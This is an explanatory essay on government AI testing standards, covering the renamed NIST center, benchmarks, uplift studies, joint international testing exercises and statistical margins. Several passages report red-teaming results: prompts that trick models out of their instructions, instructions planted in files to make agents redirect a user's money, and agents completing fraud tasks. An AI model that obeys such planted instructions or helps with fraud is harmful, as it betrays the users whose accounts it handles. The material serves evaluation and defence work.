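# Government testing standards for AI and what a national testing body can do

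## What a national AI testing body is

A national AI testing body is a government organization that measures what AI systems can do and develops the methods for measuring it. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network. The American body, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or the Center), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's older work includes calibrating instruments, selling reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and running an official time service. AI is harder to measure than the quantities in this more established work, partly because there are no agreed units for it yet.

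### The models and the tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model can be at the frontier on its release and well behind it a year later. Being general-purpose matters as much as being capable, because it makes it harder to know what to test. The maker of a program that only reads X-rays knows this in advance, but the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini write software, answer chemistry questions and translate letters, and even their developers don't have a full list of what else they can do.

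Developers increasingly offer these models as agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the Center at NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines an agent as a system that can take in information from an environment and act on it autonomously to pursue a specified goal. An agent typically consists of a generative model and software that gives it tools. The same model can do more with better tools, which makes it harder to test. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. It can involve better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or further training, and a capable model can look harmless if testers do too little of it.

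An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might check whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, whether it tends to flatter its users, or whether an instruction hidden in a stranger's email will make an agent forward the rest of the inbox. NIST records that in April 2026 the Center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. Anyone can download and run such a model, so testers need no one's permission. A pre-deployment test takes place before a model's release, so outsiders can run one only if the developer gives them access. The American and British institutes ran one together before they dropped "Safety" from their names.

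A benchmark, the cheapest common kind of evaluation, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. It might have 200 questions on computer security, each with one right answer that a program can mark. A model that gets 150 of them right scores 75 per cent. The Center asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to such tests, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov reports that a companion NIST publication separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If the testers care only about those 200 questions, and the model answers the same way every time, the 75 per cent score is exact. If they want to know how the model would do on the thousands of similar questions they could have asked, it is an estimate, with a margin of about six points either way.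 A developer may also have already trained its model on the questions. Presumably for that reason, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on data exclusive to the platform. Kelley (2026) described the platform in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Suppose researchers ask 100 volunteers with no laboratory training to each write a plan for a harmless but fiddly laboratory procedure. All of them may search the web, and a randomly chosen half may also use the AI system. Experts then mark the plans without knowing which volunteers had access to it. If 18 of the 50 volunteers with the AI system produce a workable plan, compared with 10 of the 50 without it, the uplift is 16 percentage points.

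That figure is closer than a benchmark score to what a security official wants to know. A model may answer hard questions well and still add little to what people can find with a search engine, or its users may fail to get the knowledge out of it. But testing with people is expensive, and their results vary. With groups of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval around those 16 points would run from about minus 1 to 33, so the experiment would not have established that the model helped at all. The methods are also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft of guidance to public comment only on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

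### Four jobs

Most arguments about government testing of AI treat several jobs as one, even though different people could do them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing to the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which puts dummies in cars, drives the cars into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national safety standards. Because one agency is responsible for all of these jobs, it is easy to overlook how different they are.

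Somebody has to write the testing standard, a published specification of how to run, score and report a test. For a car crash test, this means fixing the speed, the wall, the dummy and the position of the sensors. For an AI model, it means choosing the tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts, and deciding how to score the answers and what to report alongside the score. Many testing standards don't specify what result is acceptable.

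A government laboratory can run a test, and so can the developer or a hired company if they have the skill, the computers and access to the model. If two of them get different results with the same method, there is reason to look for a mistake, but if they used different methods, the methods alone may explain the difference.

A threshold is the test result at which some consequence follows. Measurement alone cannot determine it. An instrument can show how far a dummy's chest compressed in the crash, but how much compression is too much depends on how much injury a society will accept for the sake of cheaper or lighter cars. Similarly, whether the invented 16 points of uplift are too many depends on what the volunteers were learning to make and what the public would lose if the model stayed off the market. Reasonable people with the same data will set different thresholds. The federal government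 has set one for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 and keeps it classified.

The last job is acting on the result. A carmaker, for example, may not lawfully sell a car that falls short of the federal standards. With AI, a government could publish a warning, decline to buy the system, or forbid its release. A licence is permission that the law requires for an activity, such as releasing a model. The government needs legal power to forbid a release, but it can decline to buy a system as any customer can. The Center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government procures AI. The purchasing agency can act on the Center's evidence without any new law because it is the customer.

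Confusing these jobs leads to mistakes. A reader who learns that the government has tested a model may assume it passed, even though the test had no pass mark. A developer who hears that the government is writing standards may assume that permits will follow. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the four jobs a national testing body can do well, and what skills, money, access and laws it needs for each, than to ask whether the United States "tests AI".

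### Three names in three years

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Vice-President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit*). The Department of Commerce (2023) tasked it with facilitating standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments where researchers could study emerging risks. About a year later, the institute had staff and a consortium of some 280 members (Department of Commerce, 2024).

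In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This confuses standards with permits, because the companies that worked with the institute under President Biden had agreed to do so voluntarily and did not need a licence from it. The new mission dropped the word "safety" and the work on authenticating AI-generated content. It added a focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and comparisons between American systems and those of adversaries. The Center stayed inside NIST and continued to test models.

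The Trump administration gave the Center more work within weeks, in the AI Action Plan it published on 23 July 2025. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan as a set of more than 90 federal policy goals. *Total Policy Actions*, a breakdown of the plan by agency, lists a mix of tasks for the Center. It was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, look for weaknesses and foreign influence where American infrastructure relies on adversaries' AI, and check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It was also to publish guidelines so that other agencies could run their own evaluations, hold regular meetings on the subject, and help write technical standards for high-security data centers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration also wanted the Center to test frontier models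 in partnership with developers, and NIST and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the work.

None of this came with power over the developers. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, judged that most of the plan's safety-related ideas were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, though it expected some new national security rules to follow. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on frontier testing but warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency decisions. Testing still depended on agreements with the developers. The institute had made formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the Center made further ones in 2026.

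The Center's third name came from a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the following afternoon. NIST does not seem to have announced the Center's renaming separately, but the new name copies the order's phrase, and Reuters was already using it on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change from CAISI to CAISSI therefore almost certainly happened in the two weeks after the order.

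The official definition of "superintelligence" is the same as that of artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order, which borrows the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A spam filter arguably qualifies. Outside government, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In November, NIST (2026) issued an "SI Report" that was a draft classification of attacks on machine-learning systems, a topic it had already published on under the old terminology.

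The switch is also incomplete. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and that it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". In federal documents, "SI" means AI, and its use is not evidence of how capable a system is.

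### What the Center is supposed to do

NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls the Center industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial systems, and gives it six tasks:

- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
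- make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- assess security weaknesses and malign foreign influence that could come with the use of adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
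- coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office, both to develop evaluation methods and to carry out evaluations;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international standards.

These tasks are nearly word for word the ones Lutnick announced in 2025, except that "AI" has become "SI" and NIST refers to its own staff slightly differently. The renaming did not change the Center's powers.

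Almost every task on the list is either writing methods or running tests. The exception is the diplomatic task, which fits a little oddly with a measurement laboratory. NIST does not give the Center the job of deciding what result is unacceptable, or of acting against a developer whose model produces one. NIST calls both the standards and the agreements voluntary, so a company can ignore a standard or decline an agreement without any penalty from the Center.

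The Center is also limited to unclassified testing. Some questions about weapons are hard to test without secret knowledge of how the weapons work, and for those the Center has to rely on the defense, energy and intelligence agencies it coordinates with. Unclassified results may still go unpublished. ABC News reports that in August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the Center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

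## Why developers' test results are hard to compare

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They choose the tests, run them and decide how much to disclose. Most of the numbers in a system card are the company's own, though the American and British institutes test some models too. The Federation of American Scientists therefore went too far in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it complained that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors of their choice.

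The argument for common standards is that developers test in different ways, which changes their scores. Buyers, governments and rival developers therefore can't tell whether a higher score means a more capable model or an easier test. A public body with no model to sell could set one method for everyone. These claims are all plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

### What two testers can do differently

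Suppose two developers each want to know whether a new model could help someone break into computers. They might choose different sets of hacking exercises, one far easier than the other. Even if they choose the same set, they still have many other decisions to make about the test.

One developer may only state the task, while another may add worked examples, ask the model to reason in steps, and rewrite the prompt until the score stops rising. One may give the model only a command line, while the other adds web access, which may let the model find a published solution instead of working one out. The computing budget can differ too. Testers often set it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task fails it. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before they answer, and more reasoning generally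 raises both the score and the cost.

The tester then has to mark the answers. A program can check a number or a password, but free-form answers require either people, who are slow and expensive, or another model, which makes mistakes.

Safeguards also make results harder to compare. A model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it, whether or not it could have done the task. Testing with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user can get out of the product, while testing with them off shows what someone could get after bypassing them or stealing the model. Both results are useful, but comparing one developer's result with safeguards on to another's with safeguards off won't show which model is more capable.

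Two testers may have different models under the same name. A developer may test an early version and release a later one, and companies that host a model may compress it to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government institutes, warns that different hosts may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities".

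The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. If a model solves a task 20 per cent of the time, its expected score with one attempt is 20 per cent. If the tester instead allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the model fails only when all ten attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the same model's expected score rises to about 89 per cent.

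No formula can convert a whole benchmark's single-attempt score into a multiple-attempt score, or the reverse. An average of 20 per cent on single attempts could mean that the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task, in which case allowing ten attempts would raise the score to 89 per cent. It could also mean that the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case the score would stay at 20 per cent. Most real benchmarks presumably fall in between, and a reader can't tell where without the results for each task.

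The right score depends on the use. Somebody attacking a server can usually try ten times and will know when an attempt works. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's notes gets one summary and may not notice if it is wrong. Counting any success in ten attempts is a bad idea for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would score 94 per cent.

### Three joint exercises

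Governments have produced some of the best public evidence on how much these choices matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has published three joint testing exercises. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

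The first, in October and November 2024, was the simplest. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, as Singapore AISI reported in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). One benchmark consisted of school arithmetic problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps, and two used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. When the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together, they found that they had set different length limits and used different rules for extracting the final answer from the model's text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

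They couldn't debug away the gap on the second benchmark, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Singapore gave the model four examples and basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 on a scale that combines precision with completeness. Britain gave no examples and got 73.3. The Americans gave no examples either, but they asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on detailed instructions, and got 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake. The three teams had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, and the model's score moved by more than nine points. (Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, a multilingual one.)

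The next exercise, in early 2025, was mainly about languages and graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people then marked the answers again. On average, the people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

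The machine grader's marks differed from the human annotators' on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Japan's team gave details for 400 answers from one model. The annotators found 81 of them unacceptable, while the grader flagged only 41, all of which were among the 81. Relying on the grader alone would have given a failure rate of about 10 per cent instead of 20. Across the languages, the grader's most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The Japanese annotators could see the machine's marks while they worked, which if anything probably made the disagreement look smaller. Human annotators also differed from each other. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought they gave usable instructions.

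The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In the one Singapore led, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money elsewhere. The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. The verdicts of two grader models differed from those of the human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

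Those pass rates are hard to interpret because an agent could fail an innocent task by doing harm, by refusing it, or by being unable to use the tools. Canada's team noticed that the agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only got partway in Farsi, and concluded that the agents were less competent in Farsi but no safer. The French team recommended a separate pass rate for each kind of scenario.

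Britain led the other strand, on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran two more models on two benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most by far. With the plain prompt, one model succeeded in about 68 per cent of its attempts on Intercode and 11 per cent on Cybench, and the other succeeded in 57 per cent on Intercode and 8 per cent on Cybench. Two developers could therefore report very different figures for the same model's hacking ability, both accurate, because they had used different benchmarks.

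Most of the other changes had little effect. Neither a new prompt nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit barely improved results. This counts somewhat against the claim that small differences in method usually change results, though the changes were mild. The testers tried only two alternative prompts, and when they removed the Python tool, the models ran Python from the command line instead. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did lower one model's score. Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E in their analysis and, apparently by mistake, as Model F in their recommendations.

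One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. A developer could therefore change the result on about half the benchmark just by choosing how to count attempts.

A report that lists nine institutes also doesn't necessarily contain nine independent measurements. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the role of every member in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. The United States isn't listed as a participant in the multilingual or the agent exercise, although the hacking strand used a version of Cybench from the American Center. The first exercise, with three teams, one model and separately published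 scores, remains the clearest evidence that competent testers can get different answers to the same question.

### What the institutes agreed on

The Network's members met in San Diego in late 2025 and listed eight points of consensus, which appear in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most of the points describe careful experimental practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, describing it well enough for others to repeat it, checking transcripts for faults, and reporting the uncertainty. Members hadn't settled how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

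By the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, the Network's members had finished a first guide, which builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. Its most useful idea is to separate how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. The Network wants the scoring to be the same for every model. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester comparing how well models do with a given prompt should hold it fixed, while one trying to find the most each model can do should adapt the prompt to each model.

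Adapting creates a new way to cheat, even by accident. If a tester tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. The guide therefore suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final run. It describes failure to separate the two as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Testers should also:

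- report the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and how they combined them;
- say whether safeguards were on, and describe any attempt to get round them;
- check a machine grader against human marks on a sample of answers;
- record the model version, the host and the exact version of the test code, and keep full logs.

A system card that included all of this would be much easier to compare with another. But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguard testing and uplift studies, which security officials care about most and where agreement is weakest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next topic to cover.

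### Whether a common method would help

Differences in testing method matter when models' scores are close together or near a threshold. If a government had set a threshold of 80 on the reading test, Llama would have been above it in the American results and below it in the British and Singaporean results. When one model solves 10 per cent of a set of tasks and another solves 90, an error of six points doesn't change which model did better.

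Buyers would get more out of a common testing method than out of a rule that developers disclose their methods in full but test as they like. Disclosure helps experts more than buyers. The three institutes used it to explain their differences, but they also met every week and read each other's code. Rival companies are unlikely to do that, and a procurement officer has neither the time nor the training. Disclosure also didn't produce a single score on the reading test, though it explained the gap.

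A government may not have to write the testing standard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote 400 of the English prompts for the multilingual exercise. A public body's advantages are that it has no model to sell and can work with agencies that hold secret information. The Center is neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is what an American buyer needs. It is less clearly neutral between American and foreign developers, because its tasks include promoting American dominance of international standards.

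Testing methods also have to exist before anyone can standardize them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, which it found far more detailed on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. The Center and its partners could probably settle on a decent method for question-and-answer tests now, but they are still working out how to test agents.

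### What a common test could get wrong

A shared standard can lead every laboratory to make the same error. The instructions for one Intercode task were to read a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was really "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to that mistake. Every laboratory that used the benchmark unchanged would have repeated the error, and their matching results would have looked like confirmation. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. The institutes knew in 2024 that models had nearly reached that point on the arithmetic test, and used it only to practise working together.

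The usual reply is to revise the standard. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes OpenAI's call for institutions that can "update standards over time". Standards should be updated, but a new test breaks the comparison with last year's models. Testers can reduce this problem by running both versions on a few of the same models. It also helps to standardize the procedures for running and reporting a test more firmly than its questions, and to let outsiders look for mistakes. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* warns that when one body both sets a standard and verifies results against it, nobody outside is equipped to catch its errors.

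A common test would also give developers more reason to train on its questions. Keeping the questions private helps, as on the NIST platform that Kelley described. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers may see the questions as they arrive, so testers have to replace them or get firm guarantees about what the developer keeps. Secrecy also makes results harder to check, and small developers have already complained about secret criteria.

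The worry that common tests favor large firms has some merit. A test costs a small company as much as a large one, and large companies can spare people to sit on drafting committees. How much this matters depends on the test. A full Cybench run at the Network's settings would use at most a billion tokens (40 tasks, ten attempts, 2.5 million tokens each), or $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million, which any company that can train a frontier model can afford. An uplift study with a hundred volunteers and expert markers would be harder to afford, and a dozen such studies harder still. But a small developer may be better off with one recognized test than with a different questionnaire from every customer. The Network has left open whether a version of a test that needs less computing would count as good practice, and a small firm would want an answer before common tests became compulsory.

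The objection I find hardest to answer in general is that a common test can miss what is peculiar to one system.

 

In a letter to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) pointed out that frontier systems get their abilities from the model, the software around it and computing power together, so a test of the bare model may miss what a finished product can do. Results can also vary by language. Japan's team found that attempts to trick one model out of its instructions worked 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, so a common test in English would have missed most of the problem. Some questions don't apply in every country. Canada's team found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there.

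A shared minimum set of tests would deal with much of this problem. Every developer would run the same few tasks, with the same budget, number of attempts and scoring, and report the results in the same form. Each would then rerun the tasks with its best prompts and tools, and say what it had changed. The first score would let readers compare models, and the second would better show what each model can do. Developers would also add tests suited to their own products, such as fraud tests for an agent that handles bank accounts, or tests in Japanese for a product with many customers in Japan. Companies might stop at the minimum, particularly if buyers look only at the common score. A standard could require developers to explain which further tests they considered and why they left any out, though someone would have to review the explanations.

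### Who has asked for common standards

OpenAI has asked most explicitly for common testing. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed strengthening the Center as the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". In July, its chief global affairs officer praised laws in California, New York and Illinois for moving the country toward a "common baseline" (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The company later called for "common testing and independent-assessment requirements" in its appeal to Congress for mandatory national rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI also wanted to require developers to pass alignment evaluations before deployment, which goes well beyond a common testing method.

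Anthropic has put more weight on who does the testing. It says it has advocated for "well-funded teams" inside NIST, and it supports testing by both independent third parties and governments with the technical capacity. It is also franker than most about the state of the methods, and its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young". Even so, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026). ARI's own plan would hold developers' published safety frameworks to minimum federal standards.

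Companies want one federal standard partly to avoid a different law in every state. Advocacy groups also want a federal standard, but one that lets states go further. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government and not by AI companies. They also asked for compulsory independent audits.

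## How a testing standard is written

NIST usually begins by asking outsiders what they know. Its staff then write a draft, take comments from anyone who sends them, revise the text and publish it as guidance. A few documents go on to a private standards body, which may turn them into American or international standards. A developer may release several new models between the first draft and the final version.

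### From workshop to guidance

On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities met at a workshop on how to handle AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the meeting and still listed an update of NIST's main incident-response guideline as future work. NIST can also start with a written request for information. The Center did this for the security of AI agents, with answers due by 9 March 2026, and NIST expected the answers to inform both its evaluation methods and its guidelines.

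The next step is an "initial public draft". For AI 800-2, the draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST allowed 60 days for comments. It asked what the draft left out, which practices were established and which were only emerging, and when a benchmark was a worse choice than some other test. People could send anything from a marked-up copy to a list of bullet points.

In one reply, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as the aim of an evaluation, and asked that the guide treat reliability as an aim too. A model that gets 80 per cent of the questions right on every run may get a different 80 per cent right each time, which would worry anyone who planned to use it unsupervised. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), sent on behalf of civil rights groups, praised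 the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 companies, commented on an earlier draft about misuse in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024).

A regulator that makes a binding rule generally has to answer the significant comments it receives. NIST's guidance is not binding, so NIST has more freedom. It did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although it warned that disclosure law might force their release. NIST put all comments on the public record for a different document, an outline of a general AI testing standard. Publishing the comments seems the better policy. The companies whose models will be tested have the most reason to comment and the most staff to do it, and outsiders should be able to see which changes they asked for.

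### Voluntary consensus standards

In the United States, private organizations write most technical standards, for everything from screw threads to fire doors. A voluntary consensus standard is one that such an organization adopts through a process that meets the requirements in the White House budget office's Circular A-119. Anyone with an interest may take part, and no single interest may dominate. The organization must follow set procedures and allow appeals. The members must reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

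The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use these standards in their work, including when they buy things and when they regulate. An agency may depart from them if using them would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget. The Act mainly stops each agency from writing its own specification when a decent one already exists. It doesn't require companies to follow any standard.

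The circular also leaves agencies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A private committee can therefore write the method for a test while the government keeps control of the threshold. (It can keep the threshold secret too, which would be impossible if the number had to go through an open committee.)

NIST's own guides are not voluntary consensus standards, because NIST wrote them. To help turn its work into such standards, NIST has begun to write "zero drafts", texts that it develops with public comment and then gives to a private standards organization as a starting point. One of them covers AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on an outline until 12 September 2025, for use in a first full draft. It plans to submit the final text as a proposal, which the organization can rewrite or reject.

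An international standard requires another round of agreement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint committee on AI, in which each country has one vote. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, which use a similar process, to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

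The slowness has some benefits. A method that competitors, customers and foreign governments have all argued over is harder for any of them to dismiss later. But the requirement for balance may not achieve much with frontier models, because only a few companies have experience testing them at full strength with safeguards off, and the same companies would have to take the tests.

### NIST's five documents

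Five NIST documents bear most directly on how to test advanced models. In early December 2026 they had reached these stages:

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk of misuse | Second public draft, January 2025; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First public draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for evaluations | Published February 2026 |
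| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | Published March 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First public draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

NIST does not appear to have finalized either of the first two. The two finished documents are closer to research reports than to instructions, so all the guides that set out practices for testers are still drafts.

According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), AI 800-1 is mainly meant to help developers manage the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. A tester who follows it starts with a threat, such as a criminal with little training who wants to break into a hospital's network. The tester then looks for evidence of how much the model would help that person beyond what existing tools offer. The developer should decide before release whether its safeguards are good enough, and watch for misuse afterwards.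 Testing is one part of this method, and two developers could both follow it without running any of the same tests.

AI 800-2 is much closer to a testing standard. Its intended readers are the technical staff who run evaluations at developers, companies that use the models, and outside testers. The draft divides their work into three stages: defining what they want to find out and choosing benchmarks that fit, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Starting with the purpose rules out the common habit of running a popular benchmark and deciding afterwards what the score means. The draft deals mainly with capabilities but also covers agents to some extent. NAAIMES (2026), the guide from the international network of institutes, refers readers to AI 800-2 for problems the guide itself leaves out, such as the design of the software around an agent and the setup of its sandbox,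 the sealed environment in which it runs.

NIST's AI 800-4, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, covers what happens after release, when users do things that no tester thought of. NIST held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature to find out how organizations monitor deployed systems and what makes monitoring difficult. The report describes these problems but doesn't give testers a procedure to follow.

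NIST has taken on a harder kind of test, the uplift study, in SP 2400-801. Any guide to these studies has to specify who the volunteers should be, what the group without the AI system may use instead, how long everyone gets, and how to score the work. Each of these choices can change the result. Volunteers with a biology degree may gain less from a model than beginners because they need less help, or gain more because they know what to ask. Two careful studies of the same model could therefore disagree just because they recruited different volunteers.

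### How much of a score is luck

AI 800-3 applies to almost any score because it deals with sampling error, the part of a result that comes from chance in which questions the tester used and how the model answered them.

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, or 60 per cent. If the tasks are an independent random sample of similar tasks, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points, so the model's success rate on all such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent. A rival model that solves 132 tasks, or 66 per cent, is not clearly better.

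If each model took its own set of 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be 9.4 points. The rival, which scored 6 points higher, could therefore be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 15 points better. Each model would need about 500 tasks to reduce the margin to 6 points.

A cheaper solution is to give both models the same 200 tasks and compare their results on each task. If both solve 114 tasks, the rival alone solves 18, the first model alone solves 6, and neither solves the other 62, the totals are still 132 for the rival and 120 for the first model. An easy set of tasks would help both models, so much of the luck in which tasks were chosen cancels out, and only the 24 tasks that just one model solved count towards the difference. The margin of error falls to 1.96 × √((24/200 − 0.06²) / 200), or 4.7 points, which puts the rival ahead by between about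 1 and 11 points.

This doesn't always work. If the rival alone had solved 36 tasks and the first model alone 24, the totals could have been the same, but the margin of error would have been 7.5 points and the comparison still unclear. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the totals, 60 and 66 per cent, and not the result for each task.

The calculation also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced AI 800-3, calls accuracy on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy, and expected accuracy on similar questions generalized accuracy. Two extreme cases show why they need different margins:

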